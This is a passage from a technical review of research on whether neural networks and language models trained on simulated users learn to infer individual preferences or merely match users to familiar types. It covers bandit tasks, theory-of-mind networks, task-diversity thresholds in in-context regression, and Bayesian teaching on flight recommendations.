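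The table shows a translator's error in reconstructing the agent's bottleneck from the Bayes-optimal belief. A low error means the bottleneck contains little besides the belief. Errors are given in hundredths and can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Task | Error, reward only | Error, with prediction | Did reward-only agents approach the optimal score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | Yes |
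| Changing bandit, symmetric | 2.38 | 1.09 | Yes |
| Tiger, fixed, 80% accuracy | 8.04 | 2.92 | Yes |
| Hidden-goal cart | 30.51 | 13.16 | Yes |
| Tiger, moving, 70% accuracy | 7.10 | 2.30 | No |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | No |

The agents with the prediction objective approached the optimal score on every task in the table. The reward-only agents also did so on the first four tasks, although their bottlenecks were much further from the belief. An agent can therefore score well without a compact belief state, so a high score is weak evidence that it has one.

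In the two-armed bandit, the agents that made predictions had a compact belief specifically in the bottleneck. Their wide recurrent layer was further from a compact belief (21.37) than that of the reward-only agents (11.43). A researcher who examined only the recurrent layer would have concluded, contrary to the bottleneck result, that the reward-only agents had the cleaner representation.

### Asking without using the answer

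The oracle bandit is the closest of these tasks to asking a user a question. It has 11 arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives 5 points and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. The oracle gives only 0.55 points on average, less than any other arm, so the agent gives up a little reward to learn which arm is the target.

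The sacrifice raises the agent's total reward. Ignoring the small discount that the experiment applies to later rewards, an agent that pulls the oracle once and the target five times earns 25.55 points on average, compared with 14.4 for an agent that tries the arms one by one until it finds the target.

Only the agents with the prediction objective learned the optimal policy. The reward-only agents learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use its answer. In conversation, the equivalent would be an assistant that asks how much detail someone wants and then often ignores the reply. Counting clarifying questions would not detect this failure.

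Predicting rewards plausibly helps because it gives the agent direct feedback on its beliefs. An agent trained only on reward learns from the oracle's answer only when it happens to pull the right arm afterward. Training an agent to predict rewards also teaches it to remember the answer, because the answer determines the reward from every arm. The natural counterpart for an assistant would be predicting the user's next message or choice.

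The penalty on the bottleneck may also have been important. When Kuo and colleagues removed it but kept the prediction objective, the output error measured with the agent's bottleneck set from the Bayes-optimal belief rose from 3.26 to 59.34 in the oracle bandit and from 1.80 to 32.11 in the hardest Tiger task. It changed much less on the other bandits and the easier Tiger tasks. Allowing reward to train the recurrent network as well brought no clear benefit. Kuo and colleagues credit most of the improvement to prediction, but in the oracle bandit and the hardest Tiger task, the two tasks where reward-only agents fell short, the result seems to depend on both prediction and the penalty.

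They also tested the agents outside their training conditions. Agents trained on the moving Tiger task with reports that were 70 per cent accurate were tested with reports that were 80 per cent accurate. The reward-only agents averaged −25.56, while the agents with the prediction objective averaged −15.94, which was close to the optimum. Part of that gap may have existed before the change, since the reward-only agents had also fallen short on the original task. In the oracle bandit, agents trained with targets among arms 1 to 5 were then trained on arms 6 to 10, and those with the prediction objective learned the new targets significantly faster. The prediction objective therefore improved transfer, but the agents still needed further training, whereas an assistant has to serve an unfamiliar user without any change to its weights.

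### Watching other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the behaviour of simulated agents, many of which had preferences. Given an agent's past behaviour in small grid mazes, the network predicted what the same agent would do in a new maze. One part of the network summarised the agent's past episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make predictions.

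The first experiment has a known optimum. Each simulated agent moves at random, with its own fixed probabilities for five actions, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how lopsided those probabilities tend to be across a population, which the paper calls a species. If $\alpha$ applies equally to each action, an agent seen to take an action $k$ times in $n$ observations will take it again with probability

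$$\frac{\alpha + k}{5\alpha + n}.$$

Before any observation, the probability that an agent will step left is 20 per cent. After one step to the left, the probability that the next step is also to the left rises to 96 per cent in a species with $\alpha = 0.01$, where most agents have one favourite action. It rises to only 25 per cent in a species with $\alpha = 3$, where agents vary their moves.

The trained network closely followed these optimal predictions, so what it inferred from the same evidence depended on the population it had trained on. It predicted worse when tested on a different species. An assistant trained only on simulated users who are more predictable than real people would similarly infer too much from one choice. Training on a mixture of species reduced this problem, because the network learned to infer an agent's species as well as its individual habits.

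In the next experiment, the agents sought one of four objects. Before observing an agent, the network predicted no preference for any object, but it did predict sensible behaviour common to all the agents, such as moving out of corners. After observing the agent, it predicted a preference. Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalised movement for a fifth of the agents, which usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had walked past nearer objects to reach an orange one, the network predicted that it would seek orange again. When the agent had taken the closest object, the prediction was less certain, and the agent might again take whatever was close. Similarly, a user who accepts the first answer offered provides only weak evidence of liking it.

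A harder experiment used 120 neural-network agents for training and another 120 for testing. On the test agents, the network's average loss in predicting the next action was 0.73 with the correct summaries of past behaviour, and 1.12 for a version trained without summaries. As a wrong-user control, the researchers swapped the summaries between agents, and the loss rose to 1.69. For predicting which object an agent would take, the loss was 0.14 with the correct summaries, 0.36 without summaries and 0.78 with swapped ones. The wrong history was worse than none, so the predictions depended on whose history the network had.

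This rules out a population-average policy, but the network may still have only sorted agents into types. The test agents came from new training runs, yet they belonged to the same three species and preferred the same four objects as the training agents. A network that assigned each new agent to one of the 12 combinations of species and favourite object could have produced these results. To test whether the network infers anything more individual, one could swap summaries only between agents of the same species with the same favourite object and check whether the loss still rises. The network did distinguish agents within one species that followed walls clockwise from those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference the researchers had not labelled or known about, but this is still sorting into types, only finer ones.

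The network also learned to take into account what an agent could see. When the agent's favourite object moved out of its sight, the network tended to predict that the agent would return to the old location, even though the network itself could see the whole maze. It did this even when its training had included no such moves. The network learned how wants and knowledge together produce behaviour from the simulated agents, without anyone programming it in. For simple mazes, this training took about two million batches of 16 examples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the need for so much training data as a limitation of the method.

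### Good scores on new cases without the underlying rule

A network can also generalise to new cases by learning regularities that the hidden structure produces, without learning the structure itself. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* with a board of 49 covered tiles. The player uncovers tiles one at a time to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop, each generated by a simple rule.

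LSTM agents did reasonably well on boards held out from training. To test whether they had learned the rules, the researchers built a second set of boards with similar statistics but no rules. They trained a network to guess a hidden tile from the other 48, then generated boards by repeatedly resampling tiles from its guesses. The two sets did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue tiles, or in how often neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles matched.

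Fifty people also played, half on each set, with no prior training. They did better on the boards with rules, while the agents, after a million training episodes on their own set, did better on the boards without rules. On a chain, people followed the pattern without error once they had recognised it, but the agents still uncovered blue tiles to the side. People's success rate rose in the second half of a rule-based board, while the agents' rate fell. A rise would be expected if players first identify the rule and then apply it.

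With a first layer better suited to spatial patterns, the agents beat people on the boards without rules but still lost on the boards made by rules, so they were not simply weaker players. The comparison of learning speed is unfair because people had a lifetime of experience with shapes, but it does show that the agents had not reached the best possible policy. Training on boards made by rules rewarded learning those rules, yet the networks learned something easier. Kumar and colleagues argue that each architecture favours certain solutions, and that other designs or richer training might produce a different result.

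An assistant could take the same shortcut. Simulated users who are revising for an exam might want detail, worked examples and practice questions. An assistant could learn that these preferences go together without ever inferring the exam, and it would do well on new users from the same simulator. But it would go wrong with someone whose exam is tomorrow and who wants a one-page summary. A control like that of Kumar and colleagues would use artificial users whose preferences go together just as often but don't come from a goal. Because one set of users might be harder to predict, the test would also need a point of comparison, such as a person or an exact Bayesian calculation.

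### When the user is unlike anyone in training

A Bayes-optimal agent can still be badly wrong about an unfamiliar user and show no extra caution. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* by distinguishing risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from ambiguity, where they are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent compares actions only by their expected reward, so it treats a 50 per cent probability the same whether it rests on a thousand observations or on an arbitrary prior.

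Suppose one box is known to be worth zero, and another holds blue marbles of unknown value. An agent that considers −1, 0 and +1 equally likely values for the marbles expects both boxes to be worth zero, so it is indifferent between them, though many people would choose the box whose value they know.

The problem is worse for an assistant, because it may not detect that anything is unfamiliar. Suppose Ruth wants about 300 words, and leave aside her formal tone. The training population contains 80 users who want 50 words, 12 who want 200 and 8 who want 600. Suppose also that users pick the sample nearer their preferred length 80 per cent of the time. Ruth picks 350 words over 200, and then 350 over 600. Each type of training user would make this pair of choices only by making exactly one mistake. The pair therefore has the same probability for every type, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the posterior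 stays at the prior and the Bayes-optimal agent is still 80 per cent sure that Ruth wants 50 words.

Repeating the same evidence doesn't help. If Ruth made this pair of choices ten times, the posterior would still be 80 per cent for 50 words, although a training user would produce such a run only about once in 90 million cases. Other sample lengths would have favoured 200 words, the nearest preference in training, but never 300. Bayes' rule compares the available hypotheses with one another and doesn't test whether any of them fits well.

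Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the training so that an agent could respond when a case was unfamiliar. They first trained an ensemble of 20 agents separately on familiar cases. The members agree on those cases but tend to disagree on new ones, because nothing in training made them converge there. The researchers then trained another agent, the top policy, on familiar cases and on cases new to the ensemble. In the main experiments, it received only the average and spread of the values the members assigned to each action, so it could learn how to act when they disagreed.

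The tests used a colour of marble that had appeared in neither the ensemble's training nor the top policy's. The agent avoided these marbles if the new colour in the top policy's training had carried a penalty, and sought them out if it had carried a reward. The same pattern appeared in a grid world where agents moved around collecting marbles. This training therefore teaches whatever response to novelty was rewarded in the examples, rather than caution by default. For an assistant, the examples would need to reward checking with the user when the ensemble's members disagree.

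The method would probably miss Ruth at first, because disagreement within the ensemble detects unfamiliar choices, which an unfamiliar preference doesn't always produce. Each of her first two choices is ordinary, and about 16 in 100 training users would make the same pair when offered the same samples. The ensemble's members would have trained on such histories, so their predictions would agree but be wrong. They might begin to disagree after a long run of choices that training users almost never make.

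### What carries over to assistants

Small networks with no built-in version of Bayes' rule learned to update on individual evidence almost optimally, so training on scores can teach more than an average. The failures show that networks can also learn shortcuts, such as asking a question and then ignoring the answer, but they don't show how often a large language model would do so. The networks had at most a few hundred units per layer, and most started from random weights. A model that already knows a great deal about people might avoid these shortcuts or find better ones.

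Some of the tests could transfer to AI assistants more directly than the results. For example, an evaluator can give an assistant the same independent pieces of evidence in different orders and check that it reaches the same answer, without knowing the optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues note that their simulation method can also compare two agents when neither is known to be optimal, though it becomes hard to cover enough of the possible histories. This is a serious obstacle in open conversation.

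The conditions were also unusually favourable to inference. Unlike most assistants, the bandit agents saw their reward after every pull. The hidden quantity was typically a few numbers or one of a few options, and nobody had to specify how a preference, such as one for detail, would show up in language. Test episodes mostly came from the same distribution as training episodes, so the agents' prior was correct.

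The training population also differed. In the tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, the program drew a new coin or pair of machines from a continuous range of values for every episode. An agent would almost never see the same coin twice, so it could not do well by remembering particular coins. An assistant trained on 128 personas meets each of them many times, and the best strategy for that population is to match the current user to one of the training users.

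## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks learn to match when the training tasks form a finite list. They trained transformers on lists of different lengths, using a problem for which they could write down both the best matcher and the best general method. Then they checked which of the two each network resembled.

### Two exact answers to compare with

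Each task is a set of eight hidden numbers, $w$. An example pairs eight inputs, $x$, with a label, $y$. The label is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise. If the task were a user, $w$ might record how much they care about each of eight features of an answer, $x$ would describe one answer, and $y$ would be their rating. The network reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each label from the examples before it.

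Before training, the researchers drew $M$ tasks at random from a bell curve and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and new noise, so the network could memorize tasks, but no sequence repeated. The researchers then tested it on new tasks from the same bell curve. The main network trained on 128 million sequences whatever the value of $M$, so each task appeared two million times when there were 64 tasks and about 3,900 times when there were 32,768.

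The best matcher estimates the hidden numbers as a weighted average of the $M$ training tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ is the variance of the noise. A training task gets a large weight if it predicts the labels seen so far with small errors. No method has a lower average loss on the training tasks.

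The best general method is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ stacks the inputs seen so far and $y$ their labels. Ridge regression looks for the hidden numbers that best fit the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, the centre of the bell curve. It makes no use of the training list, and it is optimal for tasks drawn from the full bell curve.

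For example, suppose each task has one hidden number, the training list contains only the values 1 and 3, and a new task has the value 1.6. For simplicity, let every input be 1 and every label exactly 1.6. After three examples, the matcher's estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is 1.48. After twelve, the ridge estimate has reached 1.57, but the matcher's is still 1.00, the same mistake that left Ruth with 200-word answers.

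### From matching to general inference

With up to about 64 training tasks ($2^6$), the network's error was very close to the matcher's. It was as low as possible on the training tasks but much higher than ridge regression's on new ones. With more training tasks, the network became less like the matcher and more like ridge regression, much faster than the increase in tasks alone would explain.

To find where the strategy changes, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences from the same tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the predictions less like ridge regression, as one would expect if it made the network a better matcher. The effect reversed at the task-diversity threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks ($2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$), and further training then brought the network closer to ridge regression. The matcher still did significantly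 worse than ridge regression on new tasks at that point, so the two reference methods had not become the same.

A second test used tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network did as badly as the matcher at the midpoint between two training tasks. With 1,024, it did better than the matcher there but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

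The researchers tested whether the network could be a matcher that remembers its list of training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the matcher's list with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the network still beat the matcher, so imprecise memory of that simple kind doesn't explain its success.

Training rewarded the network only for its predictions on the listed tasks, and the matcher predicts those best. Paradoxically, the network succeeded on new tasks because it predicted the listed tasks less well than the matcher does. An assistant that finds Ruth's 300 words would likewise have to depart from the strategy that earns the most reward on its training users.

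Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, but predictions past the threshold were then further from ridge regression. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised its threshold, while changing the main network's width had no effect. Doubling the number of hidden numbers from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. This growth is modest compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially.

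### Why training passes through the general method

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the paradox as unfinished learning. They analysed kernel machines, a simple kind of learner whose internal features stay fixed, on the same regression problem. These learners pick up simple patterns before complicated ones, in three phases. At first they predict from the average of the training tasks, as a population-average policy would. Next they learn to multiply each input by its label and average the results. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of one, this average is close to $w$ for any task, including those not on the list. They need far more data to learn the finer statistics that distinguish the list from a smooth bell curve, at which point they become matchers.

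On this account, how the training tasks are distributed matters more than how many there are. Turnbull and Simon tested an extreme case with only four training tasks, each defined by three hidden numbers. They chose the tasks to average zero and to vary equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize the four training tasks after a billion samples.

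They also trained 12-layer transformers on three lists of 256 tasks each. The lists differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a bell curve. With an ordinary random list, the transformer generalized at first and then memorized. When the researchers scaled the kurtosis down to 30 per cent, memorization began later, and when they removed it, memorization did not begin during the run. Because the lists were the same length, the number of tasks alone cannot explain the difference.

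Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same shift as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained transformers on three problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and labelling items. In each, the network's predictions were close to a blend of the best matcher and the best general method. In simplified notation, the odds that set the blend are

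$$\log\frac{P(\text{matching})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the matcher's loss is on the training tasks. $C$ is how much more complex the matcher is, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each method needs. $C$ grows with the number of training tasks because the matcher has to store every one. Early in training, $C$ dominates and the general method prevails. As $N$ grows, the matcher's lower loss carries more weight, and the transformers shift towards matching. With three fitted constants, the formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression. Widening the networks weakened the penalty on complexity, so wider networks memorized more.

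Wurgaft and colleagues use this account to dispute the label "non-Bayesian" in the title of the paper by Raventós and colleagues. A learner that starts with a preference for simple strategies can rationally choose the general method, even though the matcher fits the training tasks better. The two groups disagree about which prior to judge the network by, but both groups' experiments show that a network can generalize even when that means a higher training loss.

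A third explanation concerns how quickly networks learn each method. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from varying numbers of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A matcher works out which chain produced the sequence and recalls its probabilities. The general method counts which states have followed the current one so far. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to matching, but with more, the circuit that counts transitions formed first.

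Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between two circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal. Slowing the counting circuit's learning about doubled the threshold. Feeding the chain's identity directly into the network, which made memorizing easier, raised the threshold tenfold. The second result may matter for assistants that see a persona description during training, such as the one trained by Wang and colleagues. A description that reappears with the same user is close to an identity label and could favour matching in the same way.

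An internal estimate of the user isn't enough for individual inference. The matching networks also held a compact summary of which chain they were observing. When the researchers replaced it with the summary from a different chain, the network predicted according to that other chain. So a matcher can base its behaviour on an internal estimate of the user and still be limited to the users it was trained on.

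### Whether generalization lasts

With a moderate number of tasks, a network can learn the general method and later lose it. Raventós and colleagues saw this in their smaller network when the number of tasks was below the threshold. Its predictions came closest to ridge regression partway through training, then moved towards those of the matcher. Each doubling of the number of tasks delayed the closest point by about 40 per cent. Above the threshold, they did not see this shift, even when they trained four times as long.

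Wurgaft and colleagues doubt that the general method lasts even there. Raventós and colleagues had based their claim on the network's distance from ridge regression, which kept falling. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured its distance from the matcher. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both methods, but it approached the matcher faster. They expect such a network to eventually become a matcher, perhaps after very long training. This is an extrapolation, because those networks still generalized when training ended at 100,000 steps. Under their formula, the switch could also take so long that it never matters in practice.

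Gibson and colleagues suggest that the general method does last if there are enough training tasks. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, they expect the network to generalize for a time and then memorize. Above 7,000, they argue, it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains, so it never switches to memorizing. They estimated this limit from how steeply the time to memorization rose with the number of chains, and did not observe it directly. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

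An assistant could lose the ability to infer new preferences without its reward on training users falling, because that reward rises as the assistant gets better at matching users to ones it saw in training. A developer would have to test the assistant on users with new preferences at several points in training and keep the version that served them best.

### New tasks from a different region

In the experiments described so far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested tasks from outside the training distribution in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, represented as a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on tasks from a cap around the sphere's pole and tested them on tasks from the rest of the sphere. Across training runs, the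 cap extended from 15 degrees from the pole to the full 180. In the main experiment, every training sequence had a new task from within the cap, so the number of training tasks was effectively unlimited.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees learned a specialized method that worked well inside the cap and badly outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Noise in the labels raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

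In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, so the network performed equally well on the remaining kinds of task only after it had trained on nearly every kind. Partial generalization began at about 45 degrees, where the cap covers less than 1 per cent of the surface. The exact Bayesian estimator for a cap can never give an answer outside the cap, so here too the networks did better on unfamiliar tasks by departing from that estimator.

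With few examples, the narrow networks predicted tasks inside their cap better than ordinary least squares, a standard general method, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. An assistant trained on a narrow range of users could similarly be quicker to serve people within that range but worse for everyone else.

Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of tasks and the width of the cap in 480 training runs. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside that cap. The networks needed both many tasks and a wide cap to generalize beyond the cap they were trained on. Training on ten thousand simulated users who all want between 40 and 60 words would therefore prepare a system poorly for Ruth.

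### Seen and unseen goals in meta-RL

In meta-RL the evidence is coarser, because neither strategy usually has an exact formula. *MELD* (2020), a method for learning robot control from images, trained agents on different numbers of tasks in Reacher, a simulated reaching problem. Agents trained on one task failed completely on held-out tasks, and adding tasks beyond 20 brought diminishing returns. *Meta-DT* (2024), which learns from recorded behaviour, compared 15, 30 and 45 training tasks and found that more tasks usually improved performance on test tasks, especially in harder problems.

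Neither result shows whether the system has learned general inference or only matches each new goal to the nearest training goal. Matching also improves with more training goals, because the nearest one gets closer to any new goal. If the goals lie close together, 20 may be enough for a system that only matches to perform well. Testing on goals that lie between training goals, as Raventós and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two.

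*Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) uses a stricter split, in which no training task appears among the test tasks. It argues that an agent trained only on the training tasks is unlikely to form accurate beliefs about the test tasks, and it adds imaginary tasks to the training. In a related approach, Rimon and Tamar (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, estimate the distribution that the training tasks came from and train the agent on that estimate instead of on the original tasks. They also prove that far fewer tasks suffice when the tasks differ in only a few underlying ways. For simulated users, the equivalent would be drawing a new preference for every episode from a distribution fitted to known users. This would add users who fall between the known ones, but not kinds of people whom the fitted distribution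 leaves out.

### Counting preferences, not conversations

In these experiments, $M$ is the number of distinct tasks. The counterpart for an assistant is the number of distinct preferences that the reward distinguishes, not the number of conversations or personas. For Wang and colleagues' 128 personas, $M$ is closer to 32, the number of hidden preferences. Adding a persona with a new name, job and backstory but an existing preference would give the assistant practice in recognizing that preference in different people, but not a new preference to learn.

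More conversations with the same users could make individual inference worse. Below the threshold, extra sequences from the same tasks made the network of Raventós and colleagues better at matching prompts to its training tasks and moved its predictions further from ridge regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total number of prompts at 1.2 million and spread them over between 24 and 192 tasks. More tasks, with fewer prompts for each, narrowed the performance gap between seen and unseen tasks. For a learner with fixed features, this also reduced accuracy on the training tasks. A developer who wants individual inference and has a fixed number of conversations therefore has some reason to spread them over more preferences and accept a lower score on the training users.

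No figure from these studies is a number of users to aim for. Even within these small problems, the number of tasks varies enormously:

| Problem | Training tasks needed to handle new ones |
|---|---|
| Regression with 8 hidden numbers, main network (Raventós and colleagues) | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| The same with a smaller network | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Regression with 32 hidden numbers, larger network | About 65,000 |
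| Markov chains with 10 states (Gibson and colleagues) | About 94 at first, an estimated 7,000 for good |
| Regression with 3 hidden numbers, evenly spread tasks (Turnbull and Simon) | 4 |

The studies also define success differently. In regression, one short formula works for every possible task, and a network can find it from a limited sample of tasks. There may be no comparably simple rule for inferring what people want from what they say. If so, an assistant might need far more variety in its training, or might never find a general method.

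Language models are far larger than these networks, and in the small experiments more capacity usually meant more memorizing, so a language model could memorize a very long list of users. But a language model may also start with a general method learned from text, and training on a short list of users could then erode that method instead of building it.

Repeating the experiment of Raventós and colleagues with an assistant would test directly whether it learns to infer individual preferences. A developer would train several copies on the same number of conversations, drawn from 32, 320 or 3,200 distinct preferences, and test each copy on users whose preferences lie between those of training users. Ruth, for example, prefers 300 words, which lies between the 200 and 600 preferred by training users. An assistant that only matched users to preferences seen in training would do well at 200 and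 600 words and badly at 300, whereas one that inferred individual preferences would do about equally well at all three lengths.

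## Language models and assistants trained on synthetic users

Unlike most of the small networks, a language model has already learned a good deal about what people tend to want before it trains on simulated users. If it then serves a new user well, that may be due to this earlier learning, the training on simulated users, or the evidence from the new user. The flight-booking task that van Steenkiste and Linzen describe separates these explanations fairly well, because it has an exact Bayesian solution to compare the model with.

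### Flight choices with a known optimum

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a language model recommend flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller then revealed which flight they wanted. Their hidden preference consisted of four weights, one per feature, each set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and they always wanted the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the case where all four weights are 0, there were $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible travellers, all equally likely.

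Suppose a traveller chooses a $730 non-stop flight at 10 pm over a $370 one-stop flight at 2 pm. The assistant can infer that the traveller doesn't care only about price, but it needs to see more choices to tell whether they wanted to avoid a stop or leave later.

The ideal assistant starts with all 624 travellers and discards those who would have chosen differently. It then recommends flights using the average weights of the rest. On new sets of flights, it is right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

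The untrained language models fell far short. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored 37 per cent after both one round and five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 per cent, and the best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, went from 45 to 58. People who played the assistant went from 39 to 47. Gemma did no better with thirty rounds instead of five, or when prompted to reason step by step. These models are from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are poor evidence about how an untrained assistant would do today.

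Gemma was bad at estimating the traveller's preferences and at acting on an estimate. Qiu and colleagues asked it to rate the preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then worked out which flights those ratings implied. Those flights were right 48 per cent of the time, more often than the ones Gemma recommended. When they gave Gemma the ideal assistant's posterior, written out in words, its recommendations were still right only 38 per cent of the time.

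The model was less accurate for travellers whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions. A population-average policy behaves in roughly the same way, except that this model's assumptions came from text rather than from a population of users.

### Why guesses taught more than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 dialogues, ten for each traveller. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the model learns to imitate an assistant that is given the traveller's preferences and always recommends the right flight. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it learns to imitate the ideal assistant's guesses, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives percentage accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

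| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Surprisingly, training on the ideal assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, works better than training on the correct answers. A plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test directly, is that the guesses are less noisy. They depend almost entirely on information the model also has, while the correct answers depend on preferences the dialogue has not yet revealed and so appear partly random. This noise matters because there are only 6,240 dialogues. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the most frequent correct answer after a given history is also the best recommendation.

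They do rule out two other explanations. The occasional wrong answer doesn't help simply by preventing overfitting, because Gemma reached only 45 per cent when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the correct answers with random wrong ones. The improvement also doesn't depend on the ideal assistant passing on the correct prior. When the researchers gave it a prior opposite to Gemma's own assumptions, so that it was biased as well as wrong about the travellers, its guesses still brought Gemma to 66 per cent.

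Both kinds of teaching train the model to imitate, so neither shows what training by reward would produce. Bayesian teaching also needs an ideal assistant to imitate, and nobody can build one for open conversation.

Training did not always improve a model's recommendations and its stated estimates of a user's preferences equally. After Bayesian teaching, the preference ratings that Gemma and Llama gave implied the right flight 72 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent for Gemma and 47 for Llama. Qwen's ratings barely changed (34 to 36 per cent), while its recommendations improved from 37 to 68 per cent. Qwen may hold an estimate that the rating questions don't elicit, or it may recommend well without one. Tsvilodub and colleagues have since examined these models' beliefs more closely. When the researchers trained Gemma only to state the ideal assistant's estimate, its ratings implied the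 right flight 79 per cent of the time, but it recommended that flight only 55 per cent of the time.

### From flights to hotels, shopping and people

The trained models become more accurate as they see more evidence, which rules out a policy based on the population average. They also can't be using group averages, because the simulated travellers have no age, tone or other surface cue. They could, however, be matching travellers to remembered types. All 624 test travellers were also in the training data, so a model that did this would score as well as one that inferred preferences more generally. The counterpart of Ruth, who wanted 300 words, would be a traveller who cares three times as much about price as about stops, a ratio that no training traveller has.

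Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. Without further training, the models trained with Bayesian teaching also recommended hotels, which differ in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the untrained version, and the other two models improved by similar amounts. The ideal assistant again reached 81 per cent.

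A harder test used real products from an online shop, where one simulated shopper might want a machine-washable shirt and another a size XL. After Qiu and colleagues' training, Gemma scored 73 per cent, up from 54, Llama 70, up from 59, and Qwen 69, up from 43. Models trained directly on the shopping task reached 81 to 84 per cent. Memorising 624 travellers would give a model no information about machine-washable shirts, so the training must have taught something more general than a list of users.

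That something could be as simple as a habit of recommending whatever resembles the user's earlier choices. This would be a crude form of individual inference, but it would respond to the user's evidence and work for new preferences. There are signs that the trained models learned something more refined. They did better after more informative sets of flights, such as two that differ only in price rather than in everything, while untrained Gemma did not. But they stopped improving for the most informative sets, where the ideal assistant was almost perfect.

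The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each rated their own preferences and then chose flights in five rounds. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve. They started well because real travellers are much more alike than the simulated ones, and most of them want cheap flights. When the researchers restricted the simulated travellers to preferences that people had stated, untrained Gemma scored about 60 per cent instead of 37. A first-round test on these people alone would have made the untrained model look better than it was.

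The trained models improved from round to round with people too, although only some outperformed their untrained versions by the end. They also beat the ideal assistant, whose update rule assumes that travellers never choose against their own preferences. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60 per cent of the time, and a single inconsistent choice makes the ideal assistant permanently discard the right preferences.

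### FSPO and the trouble with win rates

FSPO, the method of Singh and colleagues, moves from picking an option to writing an answer. In simplified notation, its training over users solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_\theta(x, y_1, y_2, c \mid D_u)\,\big].$$

Here $u$ is a simulated user and $D_u$ is a few of that user's earlier choices between answers. The model gets a new question $x$ with two possible answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $c$ records which one the user prefers. Minimizing the loss $\ell_\theta$ trains the model, after reading $D_u$, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before training. Because $D_u$ and $c$ come from the same user, the objective rewards inferring that user's preferences, provided users disagree.

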